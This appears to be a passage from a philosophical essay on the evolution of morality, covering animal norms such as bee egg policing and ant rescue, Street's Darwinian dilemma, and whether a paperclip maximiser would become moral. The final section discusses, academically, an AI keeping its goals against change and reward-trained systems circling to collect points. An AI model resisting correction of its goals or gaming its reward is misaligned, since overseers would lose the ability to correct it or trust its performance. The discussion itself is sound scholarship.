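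In the second step, groups grew larger and competed with one another. People depended on many others whom they hardly knew, and they identified with the group. An understanding between two hunters about how they should work together became a norm for everyone in the group. Any member could then rebuke someone who broke the norm, even if the violation had not harmed that member. This third-party enforcement turns private agreements into a moral practice.

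The best-known evidence for the first step comes from an experiment by Hamann, Warneken, Tomasello and colleagues (2011). Pairs of young children could get toys by pulling together on the ends of a rope. The apparatus gave three toys to one child and one to the other, so the lucky child had to hand over a toy to make the shares equal. In a second condition the children found the toys already divided three to one, and in a third each child pulled a separate rope. Children of about three shared much more equally after pulling together than in the other two conditions. In a similar experiment with food, lucky chimpanzees let their partners take some just as often whether or not they had worked together.

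The comparison with separate ropes shows that the children were not merely rewarding effort, since both children had worked in that condition too. But three-year-olds have already heard a lot from adults about sharing, so the experiment can't show that the tendency is innate. Captive chimpanzees don't depend on hunting together for their food, which might partly explain why they didn't show the same effect.

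Other experiments from Tomasello's group studied commitment and norms in young children. In one, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or simply joined in, and later stopped playing without explanation. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring the adult back if the two had made an agreement. When something more interesting tempted the children away, those who had made an agreement were more likely to say something or hand over their toys before leaving. Two-year-olds showed no such difference. In another experiment, children learned a new game and then watched a puppet play it wrongly. Many objected, saying things like "no, not like that", though the mistake did them no harm.

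These results fit Tomasello's account better than they fit the cake game, where nobody protests or takes leave. But the children grew up in societies with norms, so their protests at the puppet are evidence only of how readily modern children pick up norms. The claim that the same steps occurred hundreds of thousands of years ago is a reconstruction. Cross-cultural surveys and experiments with learning agents also test the link between dependence and norms.

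### Behaviour, belief and obligation

All these accounts show, at least in outline, how agents without much goodwill could come to cooperate or share. These models don't establish that cooperation actually arose this way, and Barrett and colleagues complain that Skyrms offers very little evidence beyond a few laboratory results. They also suggest another explanation for those results. A person dividing a cake may think that the other player is just like her and will do whatever she does, and so ask for half without thinking about fairness.

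Beliefs about obligation are harder to explain. In *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000), D'Arms argues that a theory of how morality evolved needs an account of what morality is, and he considers one that defines it by sanctions. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) presents D'Arms's objection as a dilemma. If the models concern only helpful behaviour, they apply to bees as well as people and leave out most of morality. If they concern human morality, they lack the guilt, blame and punishment they should contain. They even make guilt look pointless, since a greedy player who keeps losing the cake could learn to demand less simply by noticing the losses.

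The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander built many such models but came to doubt that any model of this kind could explain morality. According to Volkov, his reason was that people who punish wrongdoers also want to punish them, take satisfaction in it and feel strongly that it has to happen. Volkov replies that a model could include emotions if we define them by what they do. Guilt, for instance, would be whatever makes an agent less likely to repeat an act and more likely to make up for it. That would answer the complaint that the models leave out feelings altogether, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that guilt involves the belief that one has really done wrong, since an agent could have the right dispositions without that belief.

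Critics often say that accounts based on mutual advantage produce prudence instead of morality. On such accounts, the honest traveller keeps her word because honesty pays, and we would think less of her if we knew. This objection works against an agent who calculates before each deal, but not always against an explanation of how she came to have her character. Parents love their children partly because parents who did so left more descendants, and their love is no less sincere for that. Similarly, people who really cared about their partners may have found partners more easily than people who only pretended to. That advantage would then explain why such people exist, even though it isn't their goal. Tomasello's account works like this. Gauthier's is more open to the objection because he offers his argument to people as a reason to be moral.

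None of this yet shows that anyone has an obligation. Barrett and colleagues describe Skyrms's aim as explaining our ethical intuitions, not justifying them, and he is cautious even about the explanation. He wrote that his model was perhaps the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice, and later that this claim was "meant to be modest". In his Tanner lecture, Skyrms (2007) remarks that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable" and that we can try to change them. He needs some standard other than what has evolved to support that judgement, as Darwin did when he criticised the law of honour.

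Gauthier did want to establish an obligation. If his argument succeeds, a rational person has a reason to keep fair agreements even with someone she will never see again. But like the reasons given by Foot's hypothetical imperatives, this one lasts only as long as the interest behind it, and that interest depends on how many people are honest and how often cheats fool them. In a town where half the people are honest and cheats fool them two times in five, people do better by cheating. By Gauthier's argument, nobody there has a reason to be honest, yet it still seems wrong to give a trusting stranger an empty bag.

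### People with nothing to offer

A morality that rests on mutual benefit can leave out people who can neither help the others much nor harm them, such as someone with a severe disability from birth or a poor family in a distant country, because the others lose nothing by excluding them. Hume recognized this in the eighteenth century when he imagined creatures who lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but would not owe them justice.

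Gauthier accepted a similar limit on his theory, though he did try to protect the weak from robbery. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that Gauthier took from John Locke a rule, the proviso, which forbids people to make others worse off unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The proviso does not require people to make others better off, so it forbids a man to push a stranger into a river but lets him walk past while the stranger drowns. It is also unclear why a self-interested man should accept even the proviso when dealing with a stranger who could never be of any use to him.

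Some people at risk of exclusion have protectors. Parents have something to offer and will insist on good treatment for a disabled child. Healthy people may also agree to care for the sick because they could fall ill themselves. But an orphan has no parents to bargain for her, and no adult needs insurance against having been born disabled. Protection by parents or by the healthy also depends on someone else's wishes. If the parents stopped caring about their child, she would lose her claim to good treatment, although most of us think she would then need it more.

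Tomasello can say that norms extend beyond the needs that first produced them. Once a group teaches that "we" share food, the rule may cover members who can't hunt, and people who grew up with sympathy for their partners may feel it for others too. This is psychologically plausible, and many societies do look after people who will never repay them. But a group could equally well limit the rule to those who can hunt. In Tomasello's account, early hunters avoided bad partners, and someone too weak to hunt would have been a bad partner however fair-minded he was. His protection would depend on sympathy or a general rule of sharing, and mutual need doesn't guarantee either.

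When some people or machines are far stronger than those around them, the models predict that the strong will show restraint toward one another, but not that they will show it toward anyone else. A society of slaveholders can meet every condition in this section. The owners depend on one another, keep their agreements, divide their profits equally and rebuke any owner who cheats, but their moral practice excludes the people they have wronged most, those they enslave.

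## Whether ants, bees and other social animals have a morality

Honeybees need one another at least as much as Tomasello's early hunters did. A worker soon dies without her colony, and a queen cannot raise her young without workers. If mutual need were enough for morality, honeybees would be moral. Hardly anyone thinks they are, but it is harder than it seems to say what they lack.

### The hive-bee and its critics

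Darwin expected any sufficiently intelligent social animal to acquire a conscience, and he used the hive-bee to show how different from ours it might be. If people grew up under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Real worker bees do something similar at the end of summer, when they drive the drones, the males of the hive, outside to die. Like the imagined swallow, Darwin's bee can look back on what she has done, so if she spared a brother, she would feel troubled and conclude that she ought to have killed him.

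The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bee's method would be any milder. Darwin's example shows that intelligent creatures can live with a cruel custom, but not that they would keep it after thinking hard about it, which is what Sidgwick doubted.

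The writer and social reformer Frances Power Cobbe was more alarmed. She believed in a moral law that binds every rational being, and complained that Darwin had made right and wrong depend on accidents of natural history. On his theory, if stealing and killing had helped our ancestors to multiply, we would now regard them as duties. She predicted that general acceptance of the theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In 1883 she recalled that Darwin had smiled at what he no doubt considered her fanaticism, but she stood by her judgement.

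A theory can have bad effects and still be true, and Cobbe accepted that people would have to face the consequences if science gave good grounds for Darwin's view. Her better objection was that a feeling of duty produced by life in a hive has no authority over anyone who asks whether the killing is right. Darwin replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He proposed the same standard for human beings, so on this reading bees and humans would differ only in what the standard requires of them. But his reply doesn't answer Cobbe, because a community can benefit from wronging one of its members, and he doesn't explain why the community's benefit should decide whether killing the drones is right.

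In *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley (1894) wrote of the hive that "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights." He imagined a philosophical drone who notices that workers begin to toil as soon as they leave their cells, before experience could have taught them that work is useful. The drone concludes that they must be obeying an eternal principle, innate in every bee. Huxley wrote that a biologist who compares hive-bees with their solitary relatives sees only a mechanism that natural selection has perfected.

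The joke applies to Cobbe as well as the drone, because an inherited instinct might feel just like knowledge of an eternal law. The strength of a moral conviction is therefore poor evidence of where it came from. This does not prove Cobbe wrong, since people may also have inherited a tendency to see objects as solid, and solid objects exist.

Huxley thought that human society needs conscience and a hive does not. He argued that nobody is born fit only to be a farm labourer or only to be a landowner, and that everyone is born wanting pleasure regardless of the effect on others. Parental affection, sympathy and fear of other people's contempt restrain us, and these feelings grow into a conscience, which he called "the watchman of society". A bee is built for its job, and he thought that if it had desires at all, it could want only to do that job. Huxley's bee would therefore have no use for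 a conscience, while Darwin's bee acquires one because her impulses conflict. Huxley also supposed that there was no rivalry in a hive until a new queen appeared, which later biologists have proved wrong.

### Wilson's termites

Wilson, an entomologist at Harvard, took the thought experiment further in *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), a lecture on human values that opens with a speech by a scholar from a civilisation of termites. These termites weigh ten kilograms, write in scent and teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". Their moral philosophers regard their principles as mostly self-evident and universal. The principles include the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system, the evil of personal rights, the evil of reproduction by workers, and the joy of being eaten by one's nestmates when sick or injured. A few termite biologists cause a great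 academic controversy by suggesting that these principles reflect the peculiar evolution of termites.

Wilson wanted to show that human morality occupies a tiny part of the range of possible moralities, and that people who study only humans don't notice its limits. He expected each species to have its own inherited moral dispositions. He thought culture could modify them but never escape them altogether, because a culture that leads its members to celibacy or self-destruction favours genes that resist it. He admitted that the range of possible moralities might be narrower than his story implies. All civilisations would be roughly human if a species could build one only by communicating mainly by sight and sound, having a brain of at least ten billion neurons and living in something like a mammalian society, though he very much doubted that this was so.

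Wilson thought that if there were only one route to civilisation, scientists could derive a truly universal set of ethical premises by studying it. But they would only learn which moral code every civilised species shares, not whether that code is right. If Wilson's termites were the only civilised species in the universe, their disapproval of personal rights would be universal, but that would not make it correct.

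### Why workers destroy one another's eggs

A sterile worker leaves no offspring, so it is puzzling that natural selection could have given her any instincts. Darwin's appeal to the good of the community leaves open how selection produced them. Hale (2021) reports in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that scholars still argue about what he had in mind. The philosopher Michael Ruse thinks Darwin relied on selection between individuals, while the historian Robert Richards thinks he relied on selection between groups made up largely of relatives, which would bring Darwin close to the modern explanation.

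William Hamilton gave that explanation in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964). A gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives, since they are likely to carry copies of it. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. Full sisters in most animals have a relatedness of 1/2. A bird that gives up one chick to help her sister raise three more therefore passes the test, because 1/2 × 3 is greater than 1. If her help adds only one chick, it fails.

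Bees, ants and wasps have an unusual way of producing males. A female develops from a fertilised egg and has two sets of genes, while a male develops from an unfertilised egg and has a single set, all of it from his mother. A worker who never mates can therefore still lay eggs that become sons. In a honeybee colony she has three possible kinds of male to raise:

- Her own son gets half of her genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.
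- The queen's son is her brother. He has none of the genes that she got from her father and, on average, half of those she got from her mother, so her relatedness to him is 1/4.
- Another worker's son gets half of that worker's genes, so her relatedness to him is half her relatedness to that worker.

The last figure depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Two workers with the same father share all of his genes and half of their mother's, so their relatedness is 3/4. Workers with different fathers share only genes from their mother, so their relatedness is 1/4. If the queen has k mates who each father an equal share of the workers, the probability that any two workers have the same father is 1/k. Their average relatedness is then 1/4 + 1/(2k), and a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of that, or 1/8 + 1/(4k).

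| Queen's mates | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker shares more genes with the queen's sons than with the sons of other workers. A gene that causes workers to destroy one another's eggs can then spread, provided that the queen's eggs replace the lost ones and finding the workers' eggs takes little effort. Francis Ratnieks made this argument in 1988 and called the behaviour worker policing. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more drones, so he expected to find it in their hives.

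Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested the prediction by putting male eggs laid by queens and by workers into hives. Workers removed the worker-laid eggs much faster than the queen-laid ones. In an ordinary hive with a queen, workers lay well over one in a thousand of the male eggs, but only about one adult drone in a thousand is a worker's son.

So Huxley was wrong about rivalry in the hive. Each worker's genes do best if she raises her own sons and prevents the other workers from raising theirs. The two fishing families are in a similar position, since each would like the other to keep the limit. But workers police one another, which makes laying eggs largely a waste of effort. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to reproduce in species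 with more effective policing.

Relatedness does not fully explain why workers police one another. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, looked at 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no clear link between relatedness and who produced the males. Wenseleers and Ratnieks later found the expected pattern in a larger comparison. But European hornet workers police one another even though their queens usually mate with a single male, which makes workers more closely related to their sisters' sons than to their brothers. Policing may benefit such a colony because workers that lay eggs do less work.

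### Ants that rescue and treat the injured

Policing makes insect societies look harsh. Some ants also do things that in a human being we would call brave or kind.

Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) tied ants of the species *Cataglyphis cursor* to a piece of paper with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug the sand away, pulled at the victim's legs and bit at the thread, so they could find what held the victim even though no ant would meet such a snare in nature. They did not do this for ants from another colony or another species, so they were not just digging wherever sand had been disturbed. They also did not help nestmates that the researchers had chilled until they stopped moving, so they seem to have needed some signal from the victim.

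The African ant *Megaponera analis* raids termite nests, where termite soldiers bite off its legs. Erik Frank and his colleagues found that ants carry injured nestmates home and lick their wounds. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (2018), they report that about 80 per cent of ants with severed legs died within a day if kept away from their nestmates, compared with about 10 per cent of those that were treated. A severely injured ant, such as one that has lost five legs, thrashes about when nestmates touch it, and they leave it behind, whereas one that has lost two keeps still and lets them pick it up.

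Frank and colleagues (2024) found that Florida carpenter ants bite off a nestmate's leg when the wound is in the femur, the upper part of the leg, but only clean wounds that are lower down. Amputation raised survival after an infected femur wound from under 40 per cent to about 90 per cent. When the researchers amputated legs with lower wounds, survival did not improve, perhaps because infection spreads from there too quickly for amputation to stop it. The ants' choice of treatment is therefore a good one, but nothing suggests that they understand infection.

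Hamilton's rule explains why rescuing could evolve, since the rescued ants are relatives and go back to work, many of them raiding again within days. The rule does not explain what, if anything, the rescuer feels. Evolutionary explanations of parental love have the same limit, but human parents also grieve, worry about children who are far away and can tell us about these feelings.

### What would make it a moral practice

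Five questions help to decide whether an animal society has a moral practice:

- Is there a standard, so that some conduct counts as a departure from it and is not merely unusual?
- Do members respond differently when somebody departs from the standard?
- Do those responses enforce it, by making departures costly or less common?
- Could a member have done otherwise, and could it change its conduct because of how others will respond?
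- Can members treat the standard as a reason, for example by accepting a protest as fair or by judging their own past conduct?

Researchers disagree about how many of these abilities a norm requires. Westra, Fitzpatrick, Kristin Andrews and colleagues argue in *In search of animal normativity* (2024) that this disagreement has held up research because nobody knows what would count as evidence. They propose starting with behaviour and looking for normative regularities. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community", meaning that the members behave alike at least partly because of how they treat one another. Scientists can look for such patterns without first deciding what an animal thinks about them, much as earlier researchers made progress on animal culture by looking for behaviour that spread through learning.

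The framework mainly concerns primates, but its definition seems to fit honeybees. Nearly all workers refrain from raising sons, partly because other workers police their eggs. If this counts as a normative regularity, it differs from human norms, which vary from group to group and which newcomers have to learn. Egg policing is typical of the species, so a worker moved to another hive would have nothing new to learn. A defender of the framework could add a requirement that members learn the pattern, or could accept the bees and say that normative regularities are only the raw material of norms. The second answer is more in the spirit of the proposal.

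For policing, the answer to the questions about breach and enforcement is yes. A worker eats a forbidden egg even if it was no threat to any egg of her own, which looks to an observer like third-party enforcement. But I doubt that the bee recognizes a standard. A thermostat also corrects departures from a set temperature. A bee can destroy eggs with the wrong chemical traces without thinking of them as eggs that someone should not have laid.

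Human sanctions also work differently. When villagers reproach a man for beating his dog, he may stop because he remembers the reproach or fears another. There is no good evidence that a worker bee lays fewer eggs because she remembers losing some. Policing seems to reduce laying over many generations, as genes for wasted effort become rarer, rather than by persuading or frightening individual bees. A bee also could not judge the destruction of her eggs to be fair or unfair.

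Rescue by ants fails as evidence of morality at an earlier point. The behaviour is cooperative, sometimes impressively so, but nobody has reported that ants treat a nestmate worse for walking past a trapped ant. Without such a response, nothing distinguishes a norm of rescue from a common habit.

Darwin applied the word "obligation" to animals without a conscience. In an 1874 letter to the American philosopher Francis Ellingwood Abbott, included in the Darwin Correspondence Project's selection *Moral Nature*, he wrote that the lower social animals may be under an obligation not to kill one another habitually, because their species could not otherwise live in society. He added that no one would call this a moral obligation. It is like saying that a thermostat ought to keep the pipes from freezing. Such an obligation rules out little conduct, since worker bees kill their brothers every year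 and their society survives.

In the same letter, Darwin asked Abbott to imagine a social animal that has just begun to approve or disapprove of its own conduct, and he expected its obligations to remain largely instinctive. This makes a sharp boundary hard to draw. In a letter of 1880, also in the Darwin Correspondence Project's selection, he said that a man who jumps into a river to save a life without a second's thought deserves more honour than one who first considers how satisfied he will feel. Most of us would agree, so morality can't require people to consult their reasons before every act. The rescuer can still explain himself afterwards, and he would think badly of himself if he had stayed on the bank. The question about reasons should therefore be what a creature can do, even if it seldom does it.

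### Dogs, chimpanzees and capuchins

Animals with better memories are harder to judge. Darwin thought that a well-trained pointer that ran off to chase a hare would afterwards be dissatisfied with himself. Letters in the Darwin Correspondence Project show that his cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood thought a dog's shame was only an awareness of its master's disapproval. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested a similar idea in 2009. Owners forbade their dogs to take a biscuit and left the room, and Horowitz varied whether the dog got the biscuit and what the owner believed on returning. The dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether the owner scolded them, and hardly on whether they had disobeyed. This supports Wedgwood's explanation of the look. Dogs might still feel regret without showing it, but the look was the main reason for thinking that they feel it.

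Monkeys and apes sometimes appear to enforce rules. Darwin repeats a report that baboons follow their leader in silence when they plunder a garden, and that the others slap a youngster who makes noise. If the report is accurate, the baboons usually keep quiet and punish one who doesn't, and the youngster can learn from the punishment. But the others may slap him simply because his noise frightens them. An observer could test this by checking whether baboons who are in no danger also object.

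Chimpanzees clearly have local customs, as humans do. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, neighbouring communities choose different hammers to crack the same nuts, and females who move from one community to another conform to the habits of their new group. But we lack evidence that other chimpanzees mind when one uses a hammer their group doesn't usually use. The newcomer may copy her new group because copying is an efficient way to learn.

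The best evidence on enforcement comes from *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012). In the experiment, one chimpanzee could steal food, and another could then pull a rope that dropped the food out of the thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees did this when their own food was stolen, but not when the food was another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a close relative. So in this experiment they retaliated but did not enforce a rule against theft. High-ranking chimpanzees in captivity do sometimes break up fights without taking sides. They may be protecting a rule, or just stopping something that is unpleasant for everybody in a small enclosure.

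Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues (2015) looked for signs of disapproval other than punishment. They showed captive chimpanzees films of a chimpanzee killing an infant, along with films of hunting, aggression and other behaviour. The animals looked up to four times as long at the killing, which suggests that they did not expect it, but they did not seem more upset by it. People also stare at surprising things that they consider innocent, so the longer looking is weak evidence of a norm. It is hard to say what better evidence would be, because a chimpanzee watching strangers on a screen cannot intervene.

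On these results, chimpanzees show much more ability to do otherwise than bees do. They learn, remember who harmed them and change their behaviour when a rival is watching. Their groups have distinct habits, and individuals punish offences against themselves, but there is little evidence that the punishments enforce the habits. As for reasons, no one has observed a chimpanzee accept a protest as justified the way Tomasello's deserting hunter does, although a submissive gesture after a quarrel might contain a trace of such acceptance.

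### The monkeys and the grapes

Capuchin monkeys became famous for what looked like a sense of fairness. For *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught them to exchange a token for food, then tested two females side by side. When both got cucumber, they nearly always made the exchange. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other monkey often refused to hand over her token or to take the cucumber, and sometimes threw it away. Monkeys refused even more often when the partner got a grape without giving anything in return.

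Brosnan and de Waal suggested that the monkeys compared their own rewards with those of others and disliked the difference. Critics offered a simpler explanation. A monkey that sees a grape may come to expect one, and is then disappointed by cucumber whoever gets the grape. To separate the two explanations, researchers must show the monkey a grape that no partner receives, and those who did this got conflicting results. In a 2017 study, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees refused poorer food more often when a human handed it out than when a machine did, which suggests another possible cause, disappointment with the person.

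In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined data from 23 studies of 18 species, with 60,430 observations in all. They compared how often animals refused food when a partner was better off with how often they refused it in control conditions, and found no overall sign that animals object to getting less than a partner. The result covers only experiments in which an animal accepts or refuses what it is given, and an average across 18 species could hide a real effect in a few of them. Still, experiments of this kind had made the case for animal fairness, which is now much weaker.

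Even a clear positive result would not have shown a norm of fairness, because the capuchin with the cucumber objected to getting the worse reward herself. Similarly, a child who complains when his sister gets the larger slice shows a belief in equal slices only if he also objects when he gets the larger one, or when a stranger is cheated. In a 2010 study by Brosnan and her colleagues, some chimpanzees refused a grape more often when their partner got only a carrot than when the partner also got a grape. This finding is more relevant to morality, but it comes from a single study with a small number of animals, and the later meta-analysis gives some reason for caution about the whole method.

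### Street's argument from evolution

Cobbe reasoned that since moral truth is the same for all rational beings, Darwin's account of the moral sense must be wrong. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, starts from much the same conflict and draws the opposite conclusion. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she accepts the evolutionary account and argues that we should give up moral truths that hold independently of what anyone values. Simplified, the argument runs:

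1. Natural selection has had a great influence on what human beings value.
2. According to realists, some things are right or valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are.
3. Either the influence of selection has nothing to do with these independent truths, or selection has led us towards them.
4. If it has nothing to do with them, our values match the truths only by an unlikely coincidence, so we have no good grounds for trusting our moral judgements.
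5. If selection has led us towards them, that must be because ancestors who grasped the truths had more descendants. But there is a better explanation of why we value what we do, and it doesn't mention moral truths at all.
6. So realists must accept either general scepticism or a poor scientific explanation, and both are good reasons to reject realism.

The better explanation in step 5 is that certain attitudes caused useful behaviour. Parents who felt they had to look after their children left more surviving children than parents who did not. This is enough to explain why the feeling is common, and it would be just as common if there were no independent truth about children's welfare.

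The hive-bee example belongs to step 4. Street asks what intelligent creatures would value if they had evolved to live like lions, bonobos or social insects. An intelligent lion might feel entitled to kill another male's cubs, and an intelligent ant might care far more for the colony than for herself. Each would be as sure of its values as we are of ours. If our confidence comes from the same kind of process as theirs, it cannot show that our values are the right ones.

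Street thinks that what a creature has reason to do depends on its own values, once it has made them consistent with one another and with the facts. On this view, killing a brother can still be wrong for a human being who loves him, even if there is no independent moral law. But the sister Darwin imagined would make no mistake in killing her brother, if her values survived the same reflection. Cobbe would have seen that as a reason to reject the whole theory.

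A realist could resist step 4 by pointing out that, like Sidgwick's superior bee, we do not simply obey our instincts. Selection presumably encouraged people to favour their own group, yet many have concluded that strangers matter too. Street replies that when we criticise one value, we rely on others that selection also influenced. Checking our values against one another can reveal inconsistencies but may leave a shared error in place. This reply is strongest if only other moral beliefs can justify a moral belief. A realist who thinks we grasp some moral truths directly through reason, as we may grasp mathematical truths, will deny this but must then explain how we came to have that ability.

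Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, two philosophers of biology, dispute step 5 instead. In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017) they argue that moral thinking evolved partly because it helped people to recognise real features of their social world. Human groups had to cooperate in changing conditions, with partners of varying quality, so a fixed set of feelings would often have misled them. They needed to know which practices sustained cooperation and which destroyed it. On this account, moral facts are facts about what supports or undermines cooperation. Someone who believes that a cheat deserves no share of the meat has noticed something true about what cheating does to a hunt, and acts more successfully as a result. The truth of such beliefs therefore helps to explain why moral thinking evolved, a role that Street did not find for it.

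Sterelny and Fraser claim only that moral thinking is partly successful at tracking facts about cooperation. Moral thinking has many sources, and some of them are unrelated to those facts. Beliefs about which foods are unclean, or which neighbours are less than human, may have spread because they marked out a group or served its most powerful members. On this view, moral judgement is accurate about the main facts of cooperation but mistaken about much else. This seems more plausible than the claim that selection has made us reliable about everything or about nothing.

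It is unclear whether the facts that such a map records are moral ones. There are facts about what supports cooperation, but some practices that support it are bad, as the society of slaveholders shows. Driving the drones out of a hive saves food for the winter, so by the same account an intelligent bee who called it right might well be correct about hives. Sterelny and Fraser could answer that cooperation is more stable in the long run when everybody affected can accept its terms. That may be true of slavery, since slaves rebel, but it is less obviously true of hives, since drones have no sting to fight back with.

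Street has a more general reply to views that identify moral facts with natural ones. Something has to determine which natural facts are the moral ones, whether facts about cooperation, suffering, the survival of one's genes or something else. If our values determine it, then moral truth depends on attitudes, as she believes. If it is independent of our values, we again need to explain how creatures with our history came to identify the right facts. An intelligent bee and a human could agree about everything that keeps a hive alive, and the human might still give more weight to the drones' deaths than the bee does.

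## Whether a paperclip maximiser would acquire a morality

The imagined bee, lion and ant all evolved, so their history might give them some kind of conscience even if they didn't share our values. A paperclip maximiser need not have evolved, and it could be the only one of its kind, with no parents, partners or rivals. According to the thesis from reasoning, it would still become moral if it reasoned well enough, so the thesis is false if a brilliant maximiser could go on making paperclips for ever.

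### Intelligence without good aims

The main reason for thinking such a machine possible is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will* and which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

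Some critics draw the opposite lesson from Parfit's example, arguing that a clever enough thinker would see that the day of the week doesn't matter and, just as clearly, that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. But the man in the example already knows what day it is and how much the operation will hurt. If his preference is irrational anyway, the critics still have to explain why getting better at planning would also make him better at recognising this.

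Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any machine that had it. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is reasonably simple and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this about paperclips must believe that a human society could not design an efficient paperclip maximiser, even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy everyone if the society failed. They must also believe that a rich and determined society could not make vast numbers of paperclips itself.

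The example of the society making paperclips is weaker than it looks, because people who made paperclips under threat would do so only to survive. A better argument is based on how a maximiser could be designed. It needs to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and then carry out the plan with the highest number. A critic would have to say which of these steps is impossible for an intelligent machine, and neither seems to be.

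### Why it would keep its goal

A machine that could rewrite its own program could also change its goal, but Bostrom argues that it usually wouldn't. A paperclip maximiser would judge a change of goal, like any other action, by how many paperclips it expected to result. A version of itself that cared about people would make fewer paperclips, so by that standard the change would be a mistake.

Bostrom allows some exceptions, in which a machine might change its final goals. Other agents might be able to inspect its goals and refuse to deal with it unless it really valued keeping its word, or they might prefer it to have different goals. Some agents have final goals about their own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. A machine might also drop part of a goal that took a lot of memory to store and rarely mattered. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't have a final goal of becoming compassionate,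 because its only final goal is paperclips, but it might well need other agents to trust it.

Bostrom's argument is almost true by definition for a perfect maximiser, but it is weaker for agents with many half-formed goals. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A machine with half-formed goals might similarly be unsure which to keep, and a moral argument could then influence its choice. So the paperclip maximiser is a good counterexample to the claim that every sapient system would become moral, but we can learn little from it about less single-minded ones.

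### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that general intelligence and moral sensitivity develop together. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common basis. If so, nobody could easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton claims only that there may be such a connection, not that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

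Dung accepts that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human and write excellent papers on ethics, but says it might not care about the answers. Even if a maximiser could reconsider its goal, it would have a motive to change that goal only if the change led to more paperclips.

Humans do sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, which needs explaining. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse to eat for the sake of something they have come to care about more. He also suggests, more convincingly, that training may fix a machine's final goals by a process independent of its reasoning, even if human goals do not work this way.

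The distinction between knowing and caring may not fully answer Railton. If being responsive to someone's pain includes being moved by it, he is suggesting that machines cannot learn to think well in general without also learning to care. Dung thinks that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show something like this, namely that certain abilities require certain goals. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. Developers can train sophisticated systems to pursue something as trivial as the score in a video game, and some of these systems have moved in circles to collect points instead of playing properly. But Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also be used to train a machine to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

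The mathematician Olle Häggström described another route from intelligence to good conduct. Slightly simplified, it has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. They are common views among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third premise, which philosophers call moral internalism.

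Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give other people good advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that she does not sincerely judge that she ought to act on it. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it was not making a real moral judgement, but this does not make the machine any less dangerous. To repair the argument, one would have to show that a highly intelligent machine must make moral judgements that motivate it, which is the point in dispute.

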